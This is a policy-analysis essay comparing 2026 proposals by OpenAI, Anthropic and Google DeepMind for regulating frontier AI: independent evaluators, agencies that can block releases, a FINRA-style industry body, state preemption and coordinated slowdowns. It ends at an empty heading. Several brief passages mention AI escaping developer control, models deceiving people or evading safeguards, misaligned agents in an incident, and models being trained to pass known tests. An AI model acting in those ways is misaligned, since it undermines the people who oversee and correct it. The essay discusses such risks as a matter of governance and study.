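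In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He wanted governments to set shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills, including one to designate independent organizations that can assess AI risks and one to set standards for AI auditors. He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described this as a reversal.

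The reversal was smaller than that suggests, since the June blueprint had already included compulsory testing. The new elements were the urgency, the support for more state laws and the idea that rules might slow development itself. On releases, Lehane referred readers back to the blueprint and did not ask for the government to have the power to block them. He also described a new "alignment-evaluation gate", which OpenAI's Astra model had to pass before wider internal use. This gate is a real safeguard and applies earlier than the one in the blueprint, but OpenAI decides whether a model passes. Altman's message a few days later also relied on the company's discretion. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reported his saying that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

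Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The group was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI replied that the donation was personal, and the Brockmans reportedly backed out of a pledge to give the same amount again. The gift is therefore not evidence of company policy, but the group was helping to choose the Congress that would vote on OpenAI's proposals. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, had already written that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race while fighting commonsense guardrails.

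In November, Lehane told Axios that OpenAI would press Congress after the midterm elections for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems. Three weeks later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits on capability and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Altman endorsed the idea. OpenAI adopted a version of it on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series, and there would be a limit on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. In his own post that day, Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam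 Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

This standard is stricter than the one in the June blueprint, which let a developer publish a reply to a bad evaluation and launch anyway. Under the November principles, a developer without adequate safeguards would have to wait. But OpenAI presented the principles as a starting point for shared industry standards and named nobody to enforce them. If Congress made the limits mandatory, as Lehane's phrase implies, someone would have to decide whether a company had shown enough to proceed. An agency that could rule against the company would have the power to block that Altman asked Congress in June not to create.

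## Anthropic's proposal: an agency that can stop a release

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed giving the government the power to block models, which Altman was then asking Congress not to do. Its Advanced AI Framework describes an agency that could fine a developer, stop it from releasing more models and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Amodei argued for the proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A year earlier, the company had asked governments to require little more than disclosure.

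### From disclosure to binding rules

Anthropic backed the California and New York laws in 2025 and the Illinois law in early 2026. Amodei says the company deliberately limited its support to transparency rules. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the worst risks. Disclosure rules would do less damage if they were wrong, and they would produce evidence for more precise laws later. They were also about all that seemed politically possible, because most policymakers judged AI by what it could do at the time, when it looked like another consumer app.

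Amodei's evidence against early rules comes from Anthropic's own safety framework. He writes that when a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the work, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. The figure is rhetorical, but the framework has gone through nine versions in three years, which supports his point.

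By June 2026, Amodei thought the time for caution about legislating had passed. Mythos Preview had shown that the cyber risk was real, and policymakers had become more willing to act, although he worried that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology. This reasoning is convincing for cyberattacks, where he could point to a particular model, but less so for biological risks, which he says only may soon follow, and serious risks from autonomous AI, which he says may not be far behind. Congress would still be legislating on those before they had taken a definite shape, the same concern that made him hold back in 2024. The framework partly addresses this by having the agency review its coverage every year and by leaving particular tests out of the law.

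Amodei uses the FAA as the example for the new rules. He groups AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He therefore thinks a frontier model, like an airplane, should go through technical tests and audits, and that the government should block or reverse its release if it fails them. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.

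The comparison gives a good reason not to let a manufacturer have the last word on safety. It is less helpful on how an inspector would reach a verdict, because there is no agreed test for loss of control as there is for a wing. Amodei expects to need a different comparison eventually. He writes that the most powerful systems may before long resemble nuclear material that could go into a weapon, and would then need stricter rules. By the autumn he was also urging rival companies to slow down together.

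### How the agency would act

Anthropic (2026) would apply the rules to companies that develop models with more than 10²⁵ training operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. California's computing threshold is ten times higher, so Anthropic's would cover smaller training runs. The spending test would cover companies that spend heavily on AI research but earn little from AI. Small companies would be exempt, which weakens the charge of regulatory capture, that a large developer wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. Anthropic thinks a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

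The framework covers four dangers: AI that helps people make biological weapons, AI that carries out or assists cyberattacks, AI that escapes its developer's control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An agency limited to this list could not use its powers against a model because of political opinions in the model's output or the model's effect on jobs.

If the law covers Heron's developer, the company must publish a system card when it launches Heron, summarizing the model's abilities, limits and test results. At least every six months, it must also publish a risk report on its models as a whole, with enough reasoning for an outsider to reach much the same conclusion as someone with full access. An independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company reads the unredacted report, examines the most capable models and questions the company. The evaluator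 then publishes a review, which must state any disagreement with the company's main claims about risk. The company can protect its trade secrets but generally can't stop the evaluator from publishing concerns.

The agency reviews all these documents and may act if it finds one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
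3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The company's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with their safeguards.

The agency could therefore act against a company that had withheld information from its evaluator, even if nobody had shown that its models were dangerous. It could seek fines, or a ban on deploying further models until the company corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on who may use a model already on the market, and for what purposes. If the evaluator reported that Heron's safeguards failed after an afternoon of prompting, the agency might seek an order restricting Heron to vetted security firms. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could publish a reply and keep selling Heron to everyone.

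Anthropic also suggests ways to keep the agency from abusing its authority. Congress could require the agency to sue for every remedy, so that a judge would decide. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose temporary measures that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. Congress could also allow the agency to act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, whoever made them, and developers could challenge its remedies through fast judicial review.

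These limits address much of the Cato Institute's worry that an administration could shut down models whose output it dislikes. Such an administration could not simply declare Heron dangerous, but it could still search harder for missing paperwork at a company it disliked than at one it favored. Enforcing the rule on equal treatment would therefore require a court willing to compare how the two companies were treated.

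The procedure is less like aircraft certification than Amodei's essay implies. In the essay, the government blocks the release of any model that fails testing. The framework, however, requires the system card at launch and the outside evaluation only "regularly", so Heron could reach customers before any outsider had examined it. A ban on further models would then hold back Heron's successor. If the developer had released Heron as an open-weight model, an order to restrict access would come too late.

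The framework firmly recommends a ban on false statements, protection for whistleblowers, and civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue. But it presents the authority to block models as a set of "possible approaches" that legislators can combine as they like. It adds that they could begin with a lighter system and revisit the choice as models improve and evaluators gain experience, so it does not demand a power to block from the start. This flexibility is sensible for a new field, but it makes it less clear what Anthropic wants. If Congress passed a law with fines but no power to block models, Anthropic could fairly say that its framework had allowed for that.

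### The agency's dependence on evaluators

If Congress forbids the agency to act on its own view of the risk, the evaluator makes the most important judgment in the system. The agency can stop a dangerous model, but it must rely on the evaluator to find the danger. Suppose the evaluator clears Heron and the government's own experts are sure this is a mistake. The agency can do nothing unless it can show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time or access.

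Anthropic acknowledges that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist, but its proposal would require every covered developer to engage a qualified evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. If there were too few qualified evaluators, some developers would break the law through no fault of their own, or the agency would have to accept weak evaluators. The work would also be expensive. An evaluator that received a version of Heron without safeguards would need security that matched the damage a thief could do with it, which a small non-profit would struggle to afford. Anthropic proposes public or pooled industry funding to help such groups grow.

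Money is also a reason to doubt an evaluator's independence, because companies may look for the least demanding one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". It proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on their rigor and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. This would be a clear improvement on the White House Accord, under which each company picks its own auditor. But random assignment helps little if there are only two or three good evaluators, and an agency that rates and assigns them gains some influence over their findings.

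Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to be able to evaluate models itself, and says this might one day replace private evaluators. That would ease the shortage, but it would also undermine the rule that the agency can't act on its own assessment, unless Congress put the evaluators and the enforcers in separate bodies.

A company that candidly reported a serious danger would also be giving the agency a case against it, because the finding of catastrophic risk can come from the developer's own risk assessment. The ban on misleading statements and the evaluator's published review discourage companies from playing down the danger, but neither would help much if the evidence were ambiguous, as Anthropic's own results on biological weapons were.

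### Whether the power reaches internal use

Automated research is one of the four risks Anthropic identifies, and it arises mainly when a company uses a model for its own work. The framework would give outsiders a good view of this stage, because risk reports would have to cover any model in internal use that is substantially riskier than those on sale, and the evaluator would have to have access to the company's most capable models.

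It is much less clear that the agency could act on what it learned. The violation based on catastrophic risk concerns models "as deployed", and the remedies cover "deployment" and "already-deployed models". A court might decide that these words include internal use, because Anthropic elsewhere writes of models that a developer "deploys internally", or it might follow California's narrower definition, which excludes internal use. Under the narrower definition, Heron's developer could report that the model was accelerating AI research in a dangerous way, and the agency would have no remedy for that danger until Heron went on sale. None of the listed remedies would stop a training run either.

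Congress could settle the question with a single definition. The gap is still surprising, because Amodei had cited Anthropic's own data on models that help build their successors.

### State laws and the bill in Congress

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about what should happen to state laws if Congress acts. OpenAI wants a federal law to preempt state laws on the same risks. Anthropic says Congress should not preempt state laws unless the federal law is at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even then, Anthropic says, the federal law should displace state law only on the specific functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and compliance should not protect a company from claims under other state laws.

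Under Anthropic's condition, Congress could start with weak federal powers, but the states would then keep their own. OpenAI's blueprint would not justify preempting state law by this standard, because it includes no power to block a release.

When Anthropic announced the framework, it called for authority beyond "existing proposals in Congress". The main proposal was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft that Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released on 4 June. According to the legal research group LawAI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support a bill.

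The draft would have established CAISI in law and given it $100 million a year for three years. CAISI would have licensed private "independent verification organizations" to check twice a year whether each large developer was following its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. This improved on the Illinois audit, which covers only compliance. A developer that broke the rules could have faced fines of $1 million for each day of a violation. But the draft's transparency and audit rules included no power to stop a dangerous release, and CAISI would only have told Congress about gaps in its authority. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still have regulated what happened after deployment.

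By Anthropic's standard this was a bad bargain, and many others also disliked it. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups but called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had led a House task force on AI with Obernolte, joined other members in saying the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

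The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. The bill added a power to stop a model, which the draft had lacked, but this power is very different in design from the one Anthropic proposed.

| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
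|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The agency, or a court at its request | The Commerce Secretary |
| Grounds | One of four violations | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Stages covered | Deployment; internal use is unclear | Development, internal use and deployment |
| Duration | Until the developer corrects the violation | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable 90-day orders |
| Review by a court | Fast review, or a court's approval in advance | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
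| Penalties | Rise with global revenue | Up to $10 million a day, and prison for willful violations |

Under the bill, the Secretary could halt Heron during training or internal use without waiting for an evaluator or a judge. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and could then demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. This power is faster and broader than the one Anthropic proposes, and it depends more on one official's good faith.

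How often the Secretary could use this power would depend on how "imminent" is interpreted. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have tools to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill may already allow earlier action, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk, not a present or impending catastrophe. A Secretary could argue that a model with bad safeguards poses a present risk from the day it exists. Anthropic's term, "significant risk", is no more precise, but its framework could require an evaluator to find such a risk before the agency could act.

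The bill allows more time for the shortage of evaluators to ease. Only the largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed verifier. They would have up to a year to hire one after the first verifier with room for a client got its license. This avoids an impossible deadline but could leave the developers without a licensed verifier for some time, though the emergency power would be available during that period.

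Another clause would make these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it did against Anthropic's models in June. An administration could still give a different reason for the same action, but a developer could challenge that reason in court as a pretext.

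The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would preempt a narrower range of state laws than the June draft, but it is harsher in that the preemption has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, while leaving them free to protect children or regulate the businesses that use AI. The word "new" is ambiguous and could spare duties that states had already imposed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Trahan's office expected federal law to take over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

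The midterm elections changed the bargaining by giving Democrats both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, and would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Trahan's outline of 19 November calls this limit on displacing state laws "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

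A federal floor would leave the states with more power than even Anthropic has asked for, because Anthropic would let a rigorous federal law displace stronger state rules on the functions it covered. It would suit OpenAI's blueprint less well, since a large state could give its own regulator the power to block releases, which OpenAI does not want CAISI to have. Few developers would want to withdraw from California, so a decision there could affect the whole country. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. The July bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would clearly replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state law with faster reporting and weaker audits than the federal law would be much harder to rank.

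## Google DeepMind's proposal: an industry-funded body under government supervision

Demis Hassabis would give most of the regulatory work to a private organization funded by the AI industry and supervised by a federal agency, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each want a government regulator. He proposed the organization on 14 July 2026 in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, three weeks after Google published a more cautious version. His proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

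### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private body, but its rules bind brokers with the force of law. Brokerage firms have to belong to it, and the industry pays for it. It writes the rules itself, under a board with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) calls this kind of body a supervised self-regulatory organization and notes that Congress has used the same form for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

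The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, can overrule FINRA. It must approve FINRA's new rules and may add to or delete existing ones, though Thomas says it rarely edits them. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual broker from the industry. A firm that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Expulsion is a serious threat because a firm generally can't deal in securities with the public unless it belongs to FINRA. Lawfare lists statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight as the features that separate a body like FINRA from voluntary self-regulation. Frontier developers already have a voluntary group, the Frontier Model Forum, but it has none of these features.

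### What Hassabis would build

Hassabis's Standards Body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. The developer would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test the model for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later need secret tests of its own, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass them.

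Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", Hassabis writes, they could quickly become compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This power to block deployment would be stricter in one respect than the one in Anthropic's framework, under which a model could reach customers before any outsider had examined it. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* makes the opposite comparison: Amodei's agency could block a model from the agency's first day, while Hassabis's body would start with voluntary reviews. Both comparisons are fair. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were ready, and Thomas points out that only legislation could make the rules binding.

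The tests would apply to open-weight and foreign models too, but not to less capable models from startups or universities. It is unclear whether they would apply to internal use. A developer could use Heron internally for months before planning a release, with no reason to submit it earlier. The omission is strange because Hassabis lists recursively self-improving systems among the coming dangers. Under Thomas's version of the scheme, models used only by their developer would also have to pass safety evaluations.

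Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers "if deemed necessary". He does not say who would decide this or whether a company could refuse. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for safety coordination.

### Why a private body

Hassabis makes little direct argument against an ordinary agency. His main concern is that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He argues that the tests must therefore change often, perhaps every quarter, and that the people who write them must be as good as the people who build the models. Such people and the computing power for large-scale testing are expensive, but the industry can pay for both. In the Axios interview *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he also called the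 government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call".

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) argues against an agency more openly, describing frontier AI as "moving too fast for traditional bureaucracy". A private body could pay market salaries, and its staff could still hold the security clearances that some tests require. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

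Thomas also argues that a private non-profit would give companies some protection against an administration that wanted to punish them for opinions in their models' output. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but not the board of a private non-profit. The protection is partial, since the supervising agency would still answer to the president and could veto the body's rules.

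None of this requires a private body. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, and OpenAI has asked for competitive pay at CAISI. But Thomas argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these advantages together, though it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organizations. The argument for the private body Hassabis proposes therefore depends partly on a prediction that Congress would not give an agency the same advantages.

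### Google's softer version

Google's policy differs from Hassabis's essay. The company calls its proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework and had applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. An independent auditor would check once a year whether the developer had kept to the framework. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Anthropic, by contrast, wants outside evaluators to publish their reviews.

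Google says developers could eventually have to submit their models to substantive audits, once the FARO has agreed technical standards. It does not say that a model that failed would have to stay off the market, and its plan for frontier models does not include a slowdown. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes the audits as "voluntary". Kent Walker is Google's president of global affairs, so his summary is better evidence of company policy than Hassabis's essay. Hassabis has also had less control over the laboratory since August, when he gave up its daily management to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

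### Public praise and private opposition

Rival executives quickly welcomed the essay. Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* reported that Altman called it "a thoughtful proposal". TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quoted Nadella calling it "an important piece" and Musk calling it "a thoughtful framework overall" and a good starting point for discussion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent", but he then endorsed only the principle that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards. None of these remarks committed a company to accept a refusal from the new body.

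For a few weeks the government seemed likely to act. According to Thomas, Bloomberg reported days after the essay appeared that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a plan for a regulator modeled on FINRA that would report to the SEC. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization.

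Trump did not agree to the proposal. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk had separately told the president they were worried about who would run the body and that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk had not promised support in his public remark, but anyone who counted him as a supporter in July was wrong about what he would do.

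The three companies then went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce any of this.

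*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of the same report, gives other details. The White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved. The working group had not decided whether the new body would test models itself, since CAISI already does some of that work. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

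This plan keeps industry funding but drops the federal supervisor, so it resembles FINRA much less than Hassabis's proposal did. The nearest thing to his voluntary stage is the government's 30-day testing program, which the administration finalized in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

### Whether the body could refuse its funders

FINRA's record gives the analogy mixed support. It disciplines the firms that pay for it and expels some of them. But its examiners did not find Bernard Madoff's fraud, one of the largest in history, even though his brokerage was a member. The SEC also missed it, despite detailed warnings, so the case does little to show that a government agency would have done better. It better illustrates the danger of a narrow remit, because FINRA had authority over Madoff's brokerage but not over the investment-advice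 business where the fraud took place. An AI body that examined models only before release could similarly miss a danger in their internal use.

The number of members is a bigger problem for the analogy. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without much effect on its budget. The United States has only about five frontier developers, and if they shared the costs equally, a body that refused Heron would be refusing a company that provided a fifth of its budget. Thomas would avoid this by charging the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no developer could threaten to withhold its share. Hassabis says only that most of the money would probably come from industry.

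A body funded by industry can still refuse approval. The Food and Drug Administration collects fees from drug companies and still rejects some of their drugs. But the law requires those companies to pay, and the reviewers work for the government. A voluntary AI body would have neither protection, and a company that disliked its decision could leave.

To address the conflict of interest, Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Thomas also wants an independent majority, but thinks judgment and a readiness to confront companies matter more than scientific eminence. He also expects rivalry to help, because some developer will always gain from strict enforcement against another. That seems right when the body refuses a particular model, but rivalry seems less likely to keep the rules themselves strict and fair,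 since every member would benefit from an easy test, or from one that only outsiders found hard to pass. Vice President JD Vance had a similar suspicion, saying the companies' appeals for regulation felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse", Hindustan Times reported.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that developers should contribute their expertise, but says that companies which might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules and that the government should have final authority over standards. A well-designed supervisor could meet that demand. In Thomas's scheme, the supervising agency could ask the body for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the answer was inadequate. It could also punish a developer directly if the body would not. Under that threat, an industry-funded body might well refuse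 one of its funders. The body that the three companies are now planning has no such supervisor.

### One dangerous model under the three proposals

Suppose Heron is finished but not yet on sale. An outside evaluator tests it with its safeguards on and finds that it still carries a significant risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer disagrees and wants to launch on Monday.

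Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings with its own response, and could then launch on Monday as planned. Officials might later argue that the developer had broken its duty to put "appropriate safeguards" in place, and victims of an attack could sue, but nobody could use the blueprint to stop the launch.

Under Anthropic's framework, the finding would give the agency grounds to act. Those grounds concern models "as deployed", so on a strict reading the agency would have to wait until Heron launches on Monday. It could then seek limits on who may use Heron. The agency could block the launch itself only if Congress followed Amodei's essay instead of the framework.

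Under Hassabis's proposal, the developer could ignore the finding during the voluntary stage, or could have declined to submit Heron at all. During the compulsory stage, Heron would have to stay off the US market if the finding meant that it failed the assessment. Hassabis doesn't say where the pass mark would be or how a developer could appeal. If the body copied FINRA, the developer could appeal to the supervising agency and then to court. Google's June version would be less strict, at least in its early years, because the developer could launch Heron after attesting that it had followed its own framework.

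| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis, voluntary stage | Hassabis, compulsory stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can Heron launch on Monday? | Yes | Yes, on a strict reading | Yes | Not in the US, if it fails |
| Can anyone restrict it after launch? | No | Yes, the agency or a court | No | Not specified |
| Must the public learn of the finding? | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Can the developer keep using it internally? | Yes | Probably, but unclear | Yes | Yes |

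If Heron were an open-weight model, the agency Anthropic proposes would act too late even if it went to court on Monday afternoon. A compulsory test before release could prevent the weights from being published, provided the developer was subject to American law.

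## Slowing down together: the proposal for rival companies

The gatekeepers proposed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis would mostly judge one model at a time, which would do little to slow the field. Under the pacing proposals of 2026, all the leading developers would slow down together. Anthropic raised the possibility in June, and by mid-September Altman, Musk and Hassabis had each endorsed it in some form.

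### Why neither company slows first

Suppose Heron's developer has one close rival, which is building a model called Egret. Each company can either slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the two companies, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with Heron's developer first.

| | Egret's developer slows | Egret's developer races |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
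| Heron's developer races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival slows, Heron's developer gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing. If the rival races, Heron's developer gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. It therefore does better by racing whatever the rival does. Egret's developer reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by slowing together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the AI companies in July. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that every week a company holds back alone gives its rivals time to release something better and win over its customers, investors and best researchers.

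The result changes if both companies come to fear an accident so much that racing ahead alone is worth only 2 to them, not 4. Each would then rather slow down if it were sure the other would too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of such races, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. They use the name "Trust" for this situation, in which both sides want to pause but each fears that the other will take advantage.

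Under "Trust", each company may need only a way to check on the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement would also need penalties, because a company would gain by cheating even if it knew the other was keeping its promise.

### From a conditional offer to a plan

On 4 June, Anthropic's in-house research institute published *When AI builds itself*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems. Engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this overstates the gain in productivity. People still chose most of the research goals. Anthropic warned that if models took over that work too, the occasional misbehavior of today's models could compound as each generation built the next, until people lost control.

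Anthropic then said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if there were a way to verify a slowdown and the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Checking would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A company that kept training in secret could take the lead. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but thought this would mainly change which company was in front.

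This offer comes from a company that believes it is in the "Trust" situation. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he doubted it was a genuine call to slow down and saw no chance of a slowdown happening. Readers can't tell from the offer alone whether it is genuine, because Anthropic gives up nothing until someone builds the means of verification.

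In late July, employees of the leading AI companies petitioned the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The first signatories of the petition, "Pacing the Frontier", included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories soon passed 1,300. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

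The petition does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called its wording careful and slightly vague. The AI blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought the restraint was deliberate, because people who disagree about slowing down now can still agree to prepare for it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan warned that slowing AI could delay cures and other large benefits, but they also recommended cheap preparations in case the companies were right about automated research.

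Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because models were helping to build their successors. And the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

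1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need the government's help, and Amodei asked for a waiver from antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's, as far as they can verify compliance.

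People had been proposing pauses since 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked labs to pause large training runs for six months. No lab did. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, deceive people to any significant degree or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to prevent such behavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show these behaviors, and researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes that if a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous, they could greatly reduce the risk.

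This is a good answer to the charge that he has merely changed his mind, because both the danger and the value of extra time have grown since 2023. It is less convincing on how much time is enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who ought to stop the car, not just slow down. In his November sequel, Amodei replied to such arguments that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong.

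### What the other chief executives endorsed

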